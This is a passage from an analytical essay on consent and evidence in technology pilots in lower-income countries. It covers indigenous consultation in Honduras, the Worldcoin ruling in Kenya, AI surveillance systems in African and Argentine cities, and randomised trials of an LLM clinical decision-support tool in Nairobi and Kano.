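By this standard, neither the utility nor the landlords could consent for the tenants. The researchers might have asked a committee for a waiver, since tenants who knew about the trial could have warned their landlords and changed the result. To grant it, the committee would have had to decide that losing piped water was a minimal risk. That might be true for a healthy adult with another tap next door, but it would hardly be true for a family with a baby and no clean water nearby.

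The same distinction would apply if a ministry randomly assigned schools to use an AI tutor. A headteacher could allow the research at the school but could not consent for the pupils. If pupils could use an ordinary worksheet instead, researchers should ask them and their parents for consent. A committee might reasonably waive consent for comparing two harmless timetables, but not for giving a company the pupils' private conversations.

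Under the guidance, researchers should not run a trial of a city-wide system that poses more than minimal risk and that nobody can avoid, because they can neither get everyone's consent nor qualify for a waiver. Yet a government may be free to introduce the same system everywhere, without a comparison group, and learn much less. In a series of experiments in 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that people often disapprove of a randomised comparison between two policies even when they would accept either policy for everybody.

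Defenders of the Nairobi trial can fairly point to this inconsistency. The better response is to give an untested city-wide system as much scrutiny as a trial would get, even if its sponsor never calls it an experiment. The fact that governments impose serious risks does not justify allowing researchers to do so.

### A decision by the community

Indigenous peoples often own land together, so decisions about it belong to the group. Free, prior and informed consent is the standard by which such a community agrees to or refuses a project before it starts. People often trace this standard to Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a 1989 treaty that Honduras ratified in 1995, but the treaty sets a weaker standard.

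Convention 169 requires governments to consult indigenous and tribal peoples whenever a law or administrative decision may affect them directly. Governments must consult in good faith, through the peoples' own representative institutions, with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. The treaty does not generally give the community a veto if the talks fail. It requires free and informed consent before a government relocates people, but allows exceptions through legal procedures such as a public inquiry.

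Later law goes further. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which is not a treaty, uses the full phrase "free, prior and informed consent". In the same year the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction Honduras accepts, ruled in a case from Suriname that a state needs a people's consent for large projects with a major impact on that people's territory.

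A government that takes the standard seriously must consult the community before granting permits, while the plan can still change. It must give people the facts, including the risks, in their own language, and enough time to discuss them without threats or bribes. It must run the consultation itself rather than hand this duty to the company that wants the land, and it must let the community decide by its own procedures. COPINH's *Pueblos indígenas en Honduras* (2024), a report by a Honduran indigenous organisation, presents protocols that communities write for themselves as an alternative way to consult.

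An example from La Mosquitia, the forested region in eastern Honduras, shows that this can work. Conservationists and the government wanted to create a protected area called Warunta, and the community of Mokorón held about 30% of the area's primary forest. After an information meeting in April 2025, Mokorón asked for a second meeting that would include national officials and be open to everybody. *Progress made toward declaring Warunta an official protected area in the Moskitia*, published by the conservation group WCS, reports that people deliberated for three hours and then a majority voted to include part of their land. WCS presents this as a success, so its account may leave out some disagreements. But the community changed the process before it decided, which is a good sign that it had some control.

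Other consultations have been much less convincing. In 2016 a mining company met people in the Honduran village of Ceibita about an access road and promised jobs and investment. Legal Cultures of the Subsoil's *2016 Ceibita community consent for mining project* describes how a sister company developing the processing plant later presented the record of that meeting as evidence of consultation. But approval of a road does not imply approval of the projects that will use it. An AI sponsor could make the same mistake by treating a village's approval of a free clinic app as permission to train commercial models on the villagers' medical records.

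A government can also stage the whole consultation. Divergentes' *Three key points to understand why consultations with indigenous peoples* reports that Nicaragua's government began consultations on the Bio-CLIMA climate project after a United Nations fund had found the project unfeasible for lack of proper consultation. The environmentalist Amaru Ruiz called the new process a "simulation of consultations". If a government has already decided and people are afraid to object, outsiders can learn very little from a vote in favour.

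### Ciudad Blanca Tech Park

In July 2026 an American company, New Land LLC, was promoting a "smart city" in La Mosquitia called Ciudad Blanca Tech Park. Its videos showed skyscrapers and advanced technology, and its website offered benefits and residence based on how much people invested. Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Honduran outlet Contra Corriente, places the site at Brus Laguna, in a region that contains the Río Plátano Biosphere Reserve. Miskito, Pech and Tawahka communities there hold collective titles to large areas of land.

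Leaders and residents in Brus Laguna said nobody had formally consulted them. Rolando Eude, president of the indigenous council DIUNAT, defended the project as an attempt to develop the local economy and denied that it was a ZEDE. Other community leaders said the talks had been one-sided and nobody had properly informed the rest of the population. The company took down part of the website after the criticism began.

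New Land has a possible legal defence. Convention 169 places duties on governments, and a promotional video is neither a law nor a permit. If no Honduran authority is considering an approval, the state's duty to consult may not have begun. A company also has to describe an idea before a community can discuss it.

That defence would be stronger if New Land had taken a rough plan to the communities and asked whether they wanted to hear more. Instead, it advertised a special legal regime and residence rights to investors. Once investors have put in money, the company has less freedom to change the plan, and the community faces more pressure to accept it. The indigenous leaders' complaint is therefore ethically convincing, even if no court could yet find a breach of the treaty.

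Eude's support raises the harder question of who speaks for the territory, which an outsider cannot settle. A council president may have authority to start talks but not to commit collectively owned land. *Analysis of Cultural Uses of Land in the Indigenous Territories* (Perafán, Bourdeth and colleagues, 2024) covers kinship and customary land tenure in the region as well as formal governance. A sponsor who meets only the president could miss people whose claims come through family or custom. According to residents, the territorial titles set out how to consult people about large projects. Following that procedure would be the obvious way to resolve the dispute.

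The region has had similar arguments before, including one over an oil concession. Landa (2024) examines that case in terms of human rights and the duty to consult in *La concesión de petróleo en La Mosquitia hondureña*. Residents also face illegal mining and invasions of their land, so they have reason to be wary of another outsider's plan.

Community decisions work less well where people live in the same place but have little else in common. In the Nairobi compounds, landlords and tenants had opposing interests, and a meeting dominated by landlords might have voted for almost anything that kept landlords' bills low. A city of three million cannot bring everyone together to deliberate for three hours. It can hold a referendum, but a majority who never expect to be stopped by the police may vote for cameras whose errors fall mostly on a minority. A community's consent is therefore most convincing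 when its members bear roughly the same risks, or when those who bear more have additional protection.

### Does payment undermine consent?

Sponsors often offer money or services to people who agree to a pilot. The best-documented test of whether such offers invalidate consent is the Kenyan case against Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its device, the Orb, scans a person's irises so that the person can later prove online that they are a unique human. The Orb scans only people who come to it, so Worldcoin could ask each person for consent.

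Kenyans who signed up for Worldcoin received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or 50 dollars, nearly half the monthly minimum wage for a general labourer in Nairobi. *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, puts registrations at over 350,000, a quarter of Worldcoin's users worldwide. Michalsons, a law firm, gives a figure of over 300,000.

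In August 2023 Kenyan regulators told Worldcoin to stop collecting sensitive data, and a High Court judge halted new processing until the court could hear the case, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). A parliamentary committee then found that most people had not known enough about the data collection and that payment had induced their consent.

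Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, challenged the scans in court. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled in its favour. The companies had not done the privacy risk assessment that Kenyan law requires. They had combined several uses of the data under one agreement, and operators of the Orb had installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. The privacy policies sent disputes to arbitration abroad. Users could not withdraw consent without losing their tokens. The judge held that luring poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency defeated the purpose of informed consent.

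The court ordered the companies to delete the scans within seven days under the data regulator's supervision. According to RegTech Africa, the regulator has since confirmed that Worldcoin erased all the biometric data from its 2023 enrolment. Under the ruling, Worldcoin could return to Kenya if it carried out a proper risk assessment and stopped using cryptocurrency to induce consent. The project has continued elsewhere, and PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reported in July that the project's foundation had raised $52.5 million to offer the technology to organisations, consumers and AI agents.

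The Worldcoin judgment does not show that payment alone makes consent worthless, because much else was wrong. Operators accepted the terms for people who may never have read them, and would have done so even if Worldcoin had offered no tokens. Michalsons concludes from the judgment that a company cannot "buy" biometric consent, and that may still be a sensible rule for Kenyan businesses to follow.

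Suppose instead that Worldcoin had paid the same amount but explained the scan in Swahili, asked about each use separately, and let people delete their data later without returning the money. It would be hard to argue that an adult who accepted that offer had not consented. People accept money for dangerous jobs, and medical researchers routinely pay volunteers.

The usual worry is that a large payment makes people ignore risks they would otherwise take seriously, which ethicists call undue inducement. In two American trials published in 2021, Scott Halpern and colleagues offered patients different amounts, up to 500 dollars, to join real medical studies. They found no evidence that larger payments made people ignore the risks. This is reassuring but not conclusive for Kenya, where 50 dollars buys much more and an iris scan has risks that few people have ever had to think about.

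The Kenyan payment undermined consent in one clear way, because people had to give up the tokens if they changed their minds. Someone who had already spent the money could not afford to withdraw. A sponsor can avoid this by paying people for their time and letting them keep the payment even if they withdraw. Fifty dollars may still be too little for a permanent record of someone's eyes, but that objection concerns exploitation rather than consent. Banning payment would not fix it, since the company could then collect the same scans for nothing.

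Paying a whole community is more troublesome than paying individuals. The Kenyan users at least received the money themselves. If a sponsor pays a city's treasury, the people who gain may not be the people the cameras misidentify, and those who gain can outvote the others.

### What each side would accept

The four views of these pilots lead to different tests of consent, partly because their supporters worry about different failures.

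| View | What would count as consent | A case that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| New jurisdictions are useful laboratories | Adults choose to move to an almost empty site, understand the terms and can afford to leave | A zone that extends its rules over an existing village |
| Countries should test AI where people will use it | An accountable government approves the pilot and can end it, and users can refuse wherever refusal is possible | A ministry approves a system whose results only the sponsor can see |
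| Such pilots are usually extractive | The community helps to set the terms, and could refuse without losing anything it already had | A company offers a poor district a clinic only if it hands over its data |
| Pilots need binding conditions | Researchers ask individuals where they can and consult the group where they can't, and an independent body checks the risks | A manager consents to a serious risk on behalf of staff or tenants |

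Nevis could meet some of these tests more easily than a large city could. Destiny's future residents could sign contracts, the island's government could publish the terms, and 13,000 people are few enough for public meetings and a referendum. Janssens's plan includes a promised $250 million for the local economy, about $19,000 per resident. Supporters would call a yes vote on those terms a fair bargain. Critics would ask who would receive the money and whether islanders could reverse a yes vote once the city had its own courts and security force.

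## What city surveillance pilots have shown

A city cannot ask every passer-by for consent to AI cameras, so officials who call the cameras a pilot need another justification. They can argue that the city will learn whether the cameras work and can switch them off if they don't, but the published record gives little support to either argument. Most cities built their systems without planning how to measure the effects, and Buenos Aires permanently stopped matching faces only after a lawsuit.

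### From a camera to an arrest

Chinese companies sell many of these systems as "safe city" packages. A typical one, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks*, has thousands of cameras, software that recognises faces and number plates, and a control room where police can follow people through public space in real time. Face recognition usually works like this:

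- A camera sends video to the control room.
- Software finds each face and converts it into a set of numbers that describe its features.
- The software compares those numbers with the same kind of description for everyone on a watchlist.
- If two faces are similar enough, the software alerts the police.
- An officer stops the person, checks their identity and decides whether to detain them.

Even very accurate software can produce mostly false alerts, because so few of the people walking past are on the watchlist. Suppose 200,000 people pass a city's cameras in a day and the police are looking for 20 of them. Software that spots 90% of those 20, and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others, will produce 18 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. Police can require a closer match before the software raises an alert, but they will miss more of the people they want. The watchlist can also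 be wrong, in which case even a perfect match leads officers to an innocent person.

### Who pays, and why leaving is expensive

In March 2026, the African Digital Rights Network and the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published the most recent mapping of these systems in Africa. Its co-editor, Wairagala Wakabi, discusses it in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*. The researchers found that 11 governments had spent over $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems, including $219 million in Kenya. Nigeria spent the most, at more than $470 million, Semafor reported.

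Governments typically pay with cheap loans that tie them to particular suppliers. In Semafor's example, China Eximbank, a state bank, lends $250 million on condition that the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a control centre from Huawei or ZTE. The government gets credit it might not find elsewhere, but it has to repay the loan even if the cameras are useless.

A trial paid for with a loan is hard to treat as a trial. If a city borrows $100 million at 2% interest over 15 years, in equal yearly payments, it pays about $7.8 million a year and still owes about $82 million after a three-year test. The city must repay this whether or not it keeps the cameras on, and switching them off would save the running costs. But few mayors want to explain why residents are paying for cameras that are switched off, or risk being blamed if someone is murdered on a street the cameras used to cover.

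Leaving also becomes harder as more agencies come to rely on the system. The spread of a system to uses beyond the one that justified it is called function creep. In Jakarta, the police had 127 traffic-enforcement cameras in December 2025 and planned to have 1,000 during 2026. In May they announced that they would add face recognition linked to the national civil registry, to identify offenders when the vehicle data was unclear. The Modern Diplomacy opinion piece *AI Cities and the Global South’s Surveillance Trap* presents this as a step from road safety towards general monitoring.

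Finding drivers who use false number plates is a reasonable aim, but a camera connected to the civil registry could identify pedestrians just as easily. Once detectives depend on that connection to investigate robberies, they will oppose ending the traffic pilot because they would lose the connection too.

### Nairobi and Kampala

Huawei built its first safe-city project in Africa in Nairobi with the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom, Coda Story reports. The original contract was worth about 15 billion shillings, or roughly $170 million at the time. Huawei says it installed 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems and a command centre for more than 9,000 police officers. EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* adds that the centre served 195 police stations.

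Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the areas its technology covered. EPIC, an American privacy group, compared this with reports from Kenya's National Police Service, which showed a smaller fall in Nairobi. The Africa-China Reporting Project found that the trend had reversed by 2017, when official statistics recorded 7,434 crimes in the city.

The later rise does not prove that the cameras failed, because cameras and a better command centre may lead police to record crimes they would once have missed, and crime might have risen even more without them. Huawei's figure is also hard to attribute to the cameras, because Kenya commissioned the system after the 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping centre, when the security forces had many other reasons to change how they worked. Without a comparison with similar streets that had no cameras, nobody can say how much of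 any change came from Huawei's equipment.

Kampala's system is larger. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, ordered cameras after gunmen killed a senior police officer in 2017, and the police bought a Huawei system for $126 million. The first phase put more than 3,000 cameras in and around the capital. Police have cited cases that footage helped them solve, which is evidence that the cameras are sometimes useful, but they have not published a comparison that would show whether the cameras reduced crime. Recorded crime across Uganda fell during the pandemic and then rose by 18% in 2022, but national totals are very weak evidence of what cameras did in one city.

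The 2026 mapping found the same gap in all 11 countries. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the researchers found few prosecutions and no compelling evidence that crime fell. The researchers campaign for digital rights, and a lack of evidence does not show that the cameras have no effect. Still, the burden of proof lies with the governments and suppliers, who had the crime records and, with more than $2 billion to spend, could have paid for an evaluation.

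### Political use

The researchers also found that governments often used these systems against political opponents, peaceful dissidents and human rights defenders, according to the South China Morning Post. In Uganda, one of the better-documented cases, police arrested the opposition presidential candidate Bobi Wine in November 2020, and dozens of people died in the unrest that followed. Police later said that their cameras and face recognition had helped them find suspects among the more than 800 people they arrested.

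Some of those people may have committed violent crimes, and any police force would use its cameras to look for them. But the same search can also identify someone who only stood in the crowd, and the government that chose whom to pursue faced Wine in an election two months later. No one has shown that a court or an independent body approved the watchlist beforehand.

A more serious accusation came in 2019, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, including by getting into Wine's encrypted messages. Huawei rejected the report completely and said its code of conduct forbade such work, and Uganda's government also denied the report. The newspaper did not find that Huawei executives in China had ordered the technicians' help or known about it.

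That allegation is about phones and does not show that the street cameras were part of the operation. Huawei's denial also does not address the main problem with the cameras, which is that the buyer decides whose faces go on the watchlist. A supplier can follow its own code of conduct and still deliver a system that the buyer uses to identify protesters.

### Buenos Aires

Buenos Aires had a much stricter rule than Kampala about who could be on the watchlist. In April 2019 the city began comparing faces on its cameras with photographs of fugitives listed in CONARC, a national database of people whom courts have ordered the police to find. A ministry resolution limited the system to this purpose, and a later city law required a court order to add anyone who was not in CONARC.

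Officials described the procedure to a judge in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), the case that ended with the ruling against the city. The security ministry received the updated list every morning at seven. Its computers sent the identity numbers to the national civil registry, which returned photographs. The city had 9,500 cameras and could run face recognition on 300 of them at a time.

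The city told the courts that 2,048 people identified by the system had been brought before a judge, including some accused of murder and sexual abuse. An official note from 2019 gave an earlier total of 1,648, along with 141 people whom police had stopped but no court wanted. By that count, about one in thirteen stops was a mistake.

Many of the mistakes came from the list. Police stopped one man at Retiro station in May 2019 because of an order meant for someone with a different surname, and his identity number was still on the list six months later. Another man spent six days in detention in brutal conditions because someone had entered his number for a namesake, according to Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition*. The city blamed the courts and the database staff for these errors and said there had been none since September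 2019, when it finished adjusting the system. But the city's ombudsman warned in 2020 that the problem might not be solved, and the director of the registry that runs CONARC gave a similar warning in 2021.

Nobody measured whether the arrests made the city safer, or how many of the fugitives police would have caught anyway. The public learned of the system's other uses through a lawsuit that ODIA, a digital-rights group, filed in 2020 and the human rights organisation CELS later joined. Judge Roberto Gallardo asked the civil registry for its records and found that the city had made about 9.9 million requests for people's data, although the fugitive list contained about 40,000 names. In April 2022 he suspended face recognition and ordered the airport police, who had no part in running it, to examine the computers.

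The examiners found people in the search system who were not in the fugitive database. The court put their number at 15,459 and concluded that the city had searched for them without any legal basis. That count is probably too high because the court added 7,414 identity numbers from a file that fed the system to 8,045 from the system's own file of people, and the same person could be in both. If the two groups overlap completely, the true number is 8,045, still about a fifth of the records in the system's own file.

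The examiners also found 17 accounts with administrator rights. The user list contained names such as "Admin" and "Testing" that they couldn't link to a real person, so it may be impossible to find out who added the extra people, or why.

The city's security minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, insisted that the system looked only for fugitives and that the requests to the registry had nothing to do with it (La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema*). Police check identities for many reasons, so that might explain some of the 9.9 million requests, but not why the search system already held records of people who were not on the fugitive list. People later removed from the list should not account for these records, because Gallardo had asked for everyone on it at the launch and everyone added since.

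La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reports that the city accused Gallardo of bias and that its highest court took him off the case in July 2022. In September another judge reached much the same conclusion as Gallardo, ruling that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally because it had started without the safeguards the law required. The legislature had never set up its oversight commission, the ombudsman lacked the information needed to monitor the system, and the ministry had carried out neither an internal audit nor a study of the likely effects on people's rights.

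The lower-court judge objected to how Buenos Aires had introduced face recognition, not to the technology itself. The appeal judges agreed in the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC's *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino* (2023) and refused to ban it. Before restarting the system, however, the city must have working oversight bodies, test whether the software treats some groups of people differently, and inform residents through neighbourhood security forums. The bias test may be difficult because the city only licensed the software and the developer keeps the code secret.

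The suspension was still in force in August 2026, but two facts weaken the case as evidence that a city can end a surveillance pilot. Face recognition had been off since early 2020, when masks made it unreliable, so the judges did not have to take a working tool away from the police. The software also ran on ordinary cameras, which the city could keep using.

The city has bought many more of them since. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) reports city contracts totaling about $48 million, nearly all from 2025, including $14.2 million just for connecting the devices. In November 2025 the city also bought Clearview, a face-recognition service that searches billions of photographs taken from the internet. The city told Amnesty that the court orders were keeping it from using Clearview. If a court lifts those orders, the city will be able to search far more faces than it could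 in 2019. Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025) describes similar systems already spreading in some Argentine provinces.

Amnesty also interviewed 21 journalists, activists, pensioners and young people in the city, some of whom said they now went to fewer protests or were more careful about what they posted online. Amnesty chose people with experience of protest, and they feared police violence as well as cameras, so the interviews cannot show how often cameras have this effect. They do suggest a harm that the city's arrest figures would not measure.

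### India's hundred cities

India's Smart Cities Mission is much better documented publicly. The national government launched it in 2015 and chose 100 cities in several rounds up to 2018. The cities planned about 8,000 projects worth 1.64 trillion rupees (around $19 billion), mostly for things like roads, water and public spaces. By May 2025 they had finished 94% of the projects, all 100 had a command centre, and together they had installed more than 84,000 cameras.

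Anyone can therefore find out roughly what India built and what it cost, which is seldom possible for the African systems. Auditors and a parliamentary committee have also examined delays, contracts, idle equipment and how well smaller cities could manage the work. This scrutiny can catch waste and corruption, but a city can buy cameras at a fair price and install them on time without knowing whether they prevent crime.

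India had an unusually good opportunity to measure the effects of command centres because cities joined in rounds, so researchers could have compared those that got centres early with those still waiting. This would have required the ministry to collect crime figures and ambulance times in the same way everywhere from the start. The ministry commissioned university studies of particular services, but it never made such a comparison a condition of the funding.

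When the mission ended on 31 March 2025, only the national government's funding stopped. The cameras and command centres stayed, and the cities now have to pay to run them.

### The best case for the cameras

Supporters can cite better evidence than Huawei's. In 2019 Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on ordinary security cameras and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks. Most of the studies came from Britain and the United States.

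Studies in two Latin American cities found similar results. Ignacio Munyo and Martín Rossi found that police-monitored cameras in Montevideo reduced crime by about a fifth in the areas they covered, without pushing it elsewhere. In Medellín, Santiago Gómez, Daniel Mejía and Santiago Tobón also found less crime near new cameras, although the police had no extra staff to watch them. The cameras seem to have worked by deterring offenders.

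These studies make it plausible that Nairobi's cameras prevented some crime. They also weaken the case for adding face recognition, because plain cameras achieved these results without a watchlist. A supplier who wants a city to pay for AI should have to show how much it adds to what plain cameras already achieve.

The evidence on traffic is also good. A 2010 Cochrane review of speed cameras found that crashes near them fell in every study, by 8% to 49%, though the studies were of moderate quality at best. A speed camera needs to read number plates but not recognise faces, so a city can get most of this benefit without the link that Jakarta is adding.

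Faster emergency response is probably the most appealing argument for a command centre, and the least tested. A Safaricom manager said the Nairobi system had drastically improved emergency response and cooperation between agencies. This is plausible because a dispatcher who can see a crash knows what to send. Publishing response times from before and after the system was installed, for districts with and without cameras, would be an easy way to check.

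Governments that know little about their own cities also have a fair claim to better information. In 2020 many Indian cities turned their command centres into Covid-19 control rooms, where staff tracked cases, ambulances and hospital beds. Few people would object to this function creep, but a rule against every new use would have prevented it. A better rule would allow new uses in an emergency but require that they be made public and expire unless elected representatives renew them.

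### What would make it a test

A city that wants to learn something from its cameras has to start before it installs them. It needs a baseline, meaning at least a year of figures on crime, response times and wrongful stops, and it needs comparison areas. Officials could pick 40 similar districts and draw lots for the 20 that get cameras first. Suppose recorded robberies then change like this:

| | Year before | Year with cameras | Change |
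|---|---|---|---|
| 20 districts with cameras | 1,000 | 850 | −150 |
| 20 districts without | 1,000 | 920 | −80 |

Robberies fell by 150, or 15%, but they would probably have fallen by 80 without the cameras, so the best estimate of the cameras' effect is 70 fewer robberies, or about 7%. A supplier looking only at the first row could still advertise the 15% fall. The city should also check whether robbers moved to neighbouring streets. A survey asking residents whether they had been robbed would help too, because cameras can change how many crimes the police record. To find out what face recognition adds, the city needs a third group of districts with ordinary cameras only.

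The city should write a stopping rule before it has any results to defend. It might end the test if police wrongly stop more than one person for every 50 they correctly identify. Buenos Aires recorded 141 wrongful stops and 1,648 correct ones, more than four times the wrongful stops that rule would allow. The city should also suspend the system at once if police search for anyone outside the legal list or use it at a protest without court approval, because comparing robbery rates will not reveal political abuse. Someone outside the police needs access to the search records and the power to switch the system off.

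A pilot also needs deadlines for deleting its data. The software can discard unmatched faces within seconds, and the city can erase ordinary footage after a few weeks unless a court needs it as evidence. When the test ends, an outside examiner should confirm that the watchlist and the stored face data are gone, including any copies the supplier holds. Otherwise the city can keep a record of where people went even after it turns off the cameras.

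The contract has to match the length of the test. A city could rent equipment for 18 months, with a fixed fee for leaving early, and borrow for a permanent system only if the results justify one. Renting will cost more per camera, and some suppliers will refuse a small contract that may not lead to more business. The extra cost is worth paying if there is a real chance that the city will decide not to keep the cameras.

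Written rules would not be enough. Buenos Aires had a legal limit on its watchlist and a law creating an oversight commission, but the commission never met. The appeal judges made the safeguards a condition of switching the system back on. A city with no system yet can likewise keep its cameras off until the people who can stop the test are in their posts.

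## What participants gained from AI trials

Researchers can test AI tools properly more easily in clinics, schools and small businesses than on streets monitored by cameras, because they can give a tool to some people and withhold it from others. Several teams have done this in lower-income countries. Such trials are few, as Rokach found for medicine, but they can be used to check the claim that local trials benefit local people.

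How much participants appear to have gained from AI trials depends on what researchers count. Many medical AI studies count mistakes in patients' notes, although patients care more about whether they recover.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model during the visit. A green mark means the model flagged no concerns, and a yellow mark comes with advice that the officer can skip. A red mark comes with a warning that the officer must read before going on but can still ignore.

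Penda gave the tool to a random half of its officers in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

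These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to just under 50%. The improvement is useful, but treatment errors remained common.

The doctors judged only the notes and never met the patients. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end), and a fuller note can look like better care even when the care is the same. Pairs of doctors also agreed only modestly on whether a given note contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and chose the panel, and seven of the 18 authors work there.

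When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain the gap, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. How patients feel about a visit can also be misleading about the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medicine, perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

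The tool also had drawbacks. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13 without. Staff filed seven safety reports in the AI group and five in the comparison group, and one patient died in each group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm, but they thought both deaths might have been preventable. In the AI group, the model had recommended oxygen for a sick infant at a time when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. In the comparison group, where the software ran silently for research, it flagged a young adult with chest pain, but the officer could not see the warning.

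That second death is uncomfortable because a warning existed and the study design hid it. Penda can fairly defend withholding ordinary advice, because nobody yet knew whether the warnings did more good than harm, and the trial compared the groups to find out. But in a future trial, a doctor could review the few alerts in both groups that suggest someone may die within hours.

### Did the patients get better?

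A stronger test began four days after the rollout ended. The Gates Foundation funded it, and PATH, an American health nonprofit, sponsored it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the results for 9,691 patients, who saw 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers again randomly assigned officers to work with or without the tool. They phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost track of very few.

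The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to a hospital, missed diagnoses and deaths. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) nevertheless reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures in the same trial. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Kawangware had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the comparison group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If officers with the tool worked more often in clinics where failures were common, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers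 estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish a decrease.

The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of five would be well worth having. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, it would mean about 2,000 fewer failures, and the model would cost around $16,000 at the trial's average of four cents per patient. But the researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, and a realistic benefit is probably smaller. Bilal Mateen of PATH told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect it. The team considered extending this trial but decided against it.

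Two features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult during the earlier rollout and learned from it. Korom and colleagues found that officers began to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. Penda had also coached officers to act on alerts during most of the rollout, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

The notes improved again. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record more highly in the AI group. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, which was more than the cost of running the model, although that cost excludes software development and staff time. Officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, or at finding high blood pressure or malnutrition.

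The doctors also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A human is supposed to catch such advice, but the doctors thought officers had made the wrong choice about whether to follow it in 72% of the cases. An earlier safety study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), reports that using such a tool fully removed the risk in the clinician's first notes in only 8% of visits. It also warns that clinicians took up harmful and helpful advice at different rates. Six patients died during the randomised trial. Reviewers linked none of the deaths to the tool, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

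Some patients have clearly benefited. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such a case barely changes average outcomes, though it matters a great deal to the family. Her account also shows that at least some Penda patients were still benefiting from the tool in 2026.

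### A harder test in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) checked whether better notes mean better care. The study took place in two private clinics in Kano, the Nigerian city where Pfizer tested Trovan. This time, ethics committees in Kano State and at Yale University approved the study beforehand, and patients gave informed consent.

Each of the 660 patients first saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from an AI model and wrote a revised plan. The patient then saw a doctor, who made an independent diagnosis and provided the treatment. Afterwards the doctor compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which one had used AI. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections to patients with relevant symptoms, so they did not have to rely on opinion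 alone for these conditions.

Health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the written notes preferred the revised plans, much as the reviewers in Nairobi had. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With AI feedback, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who would have tested negative, but more anaemia and urinary infection tests for patients who would have tested negative for those conditions. They did not detect a significantly larger share of the real cases.

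One reason is that the model could use only what the health worker had written down. If the worker missed a symptom, the AI could produce a coherent plan for the wrong illness. Giving the model the doctor's recorded symptoms closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

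The Kano result weakens the inference that better notes lead to healthier patients, and the most favourable claims about AI Consult depend on that inference. It does not contradict the Nairobi trial, where a modest benefit to patients remains possible, because the two trials differed. The health workers in Kano had less training than Penda's officers, used a prototype, and saw many patients they would normally have referred to a doctor.

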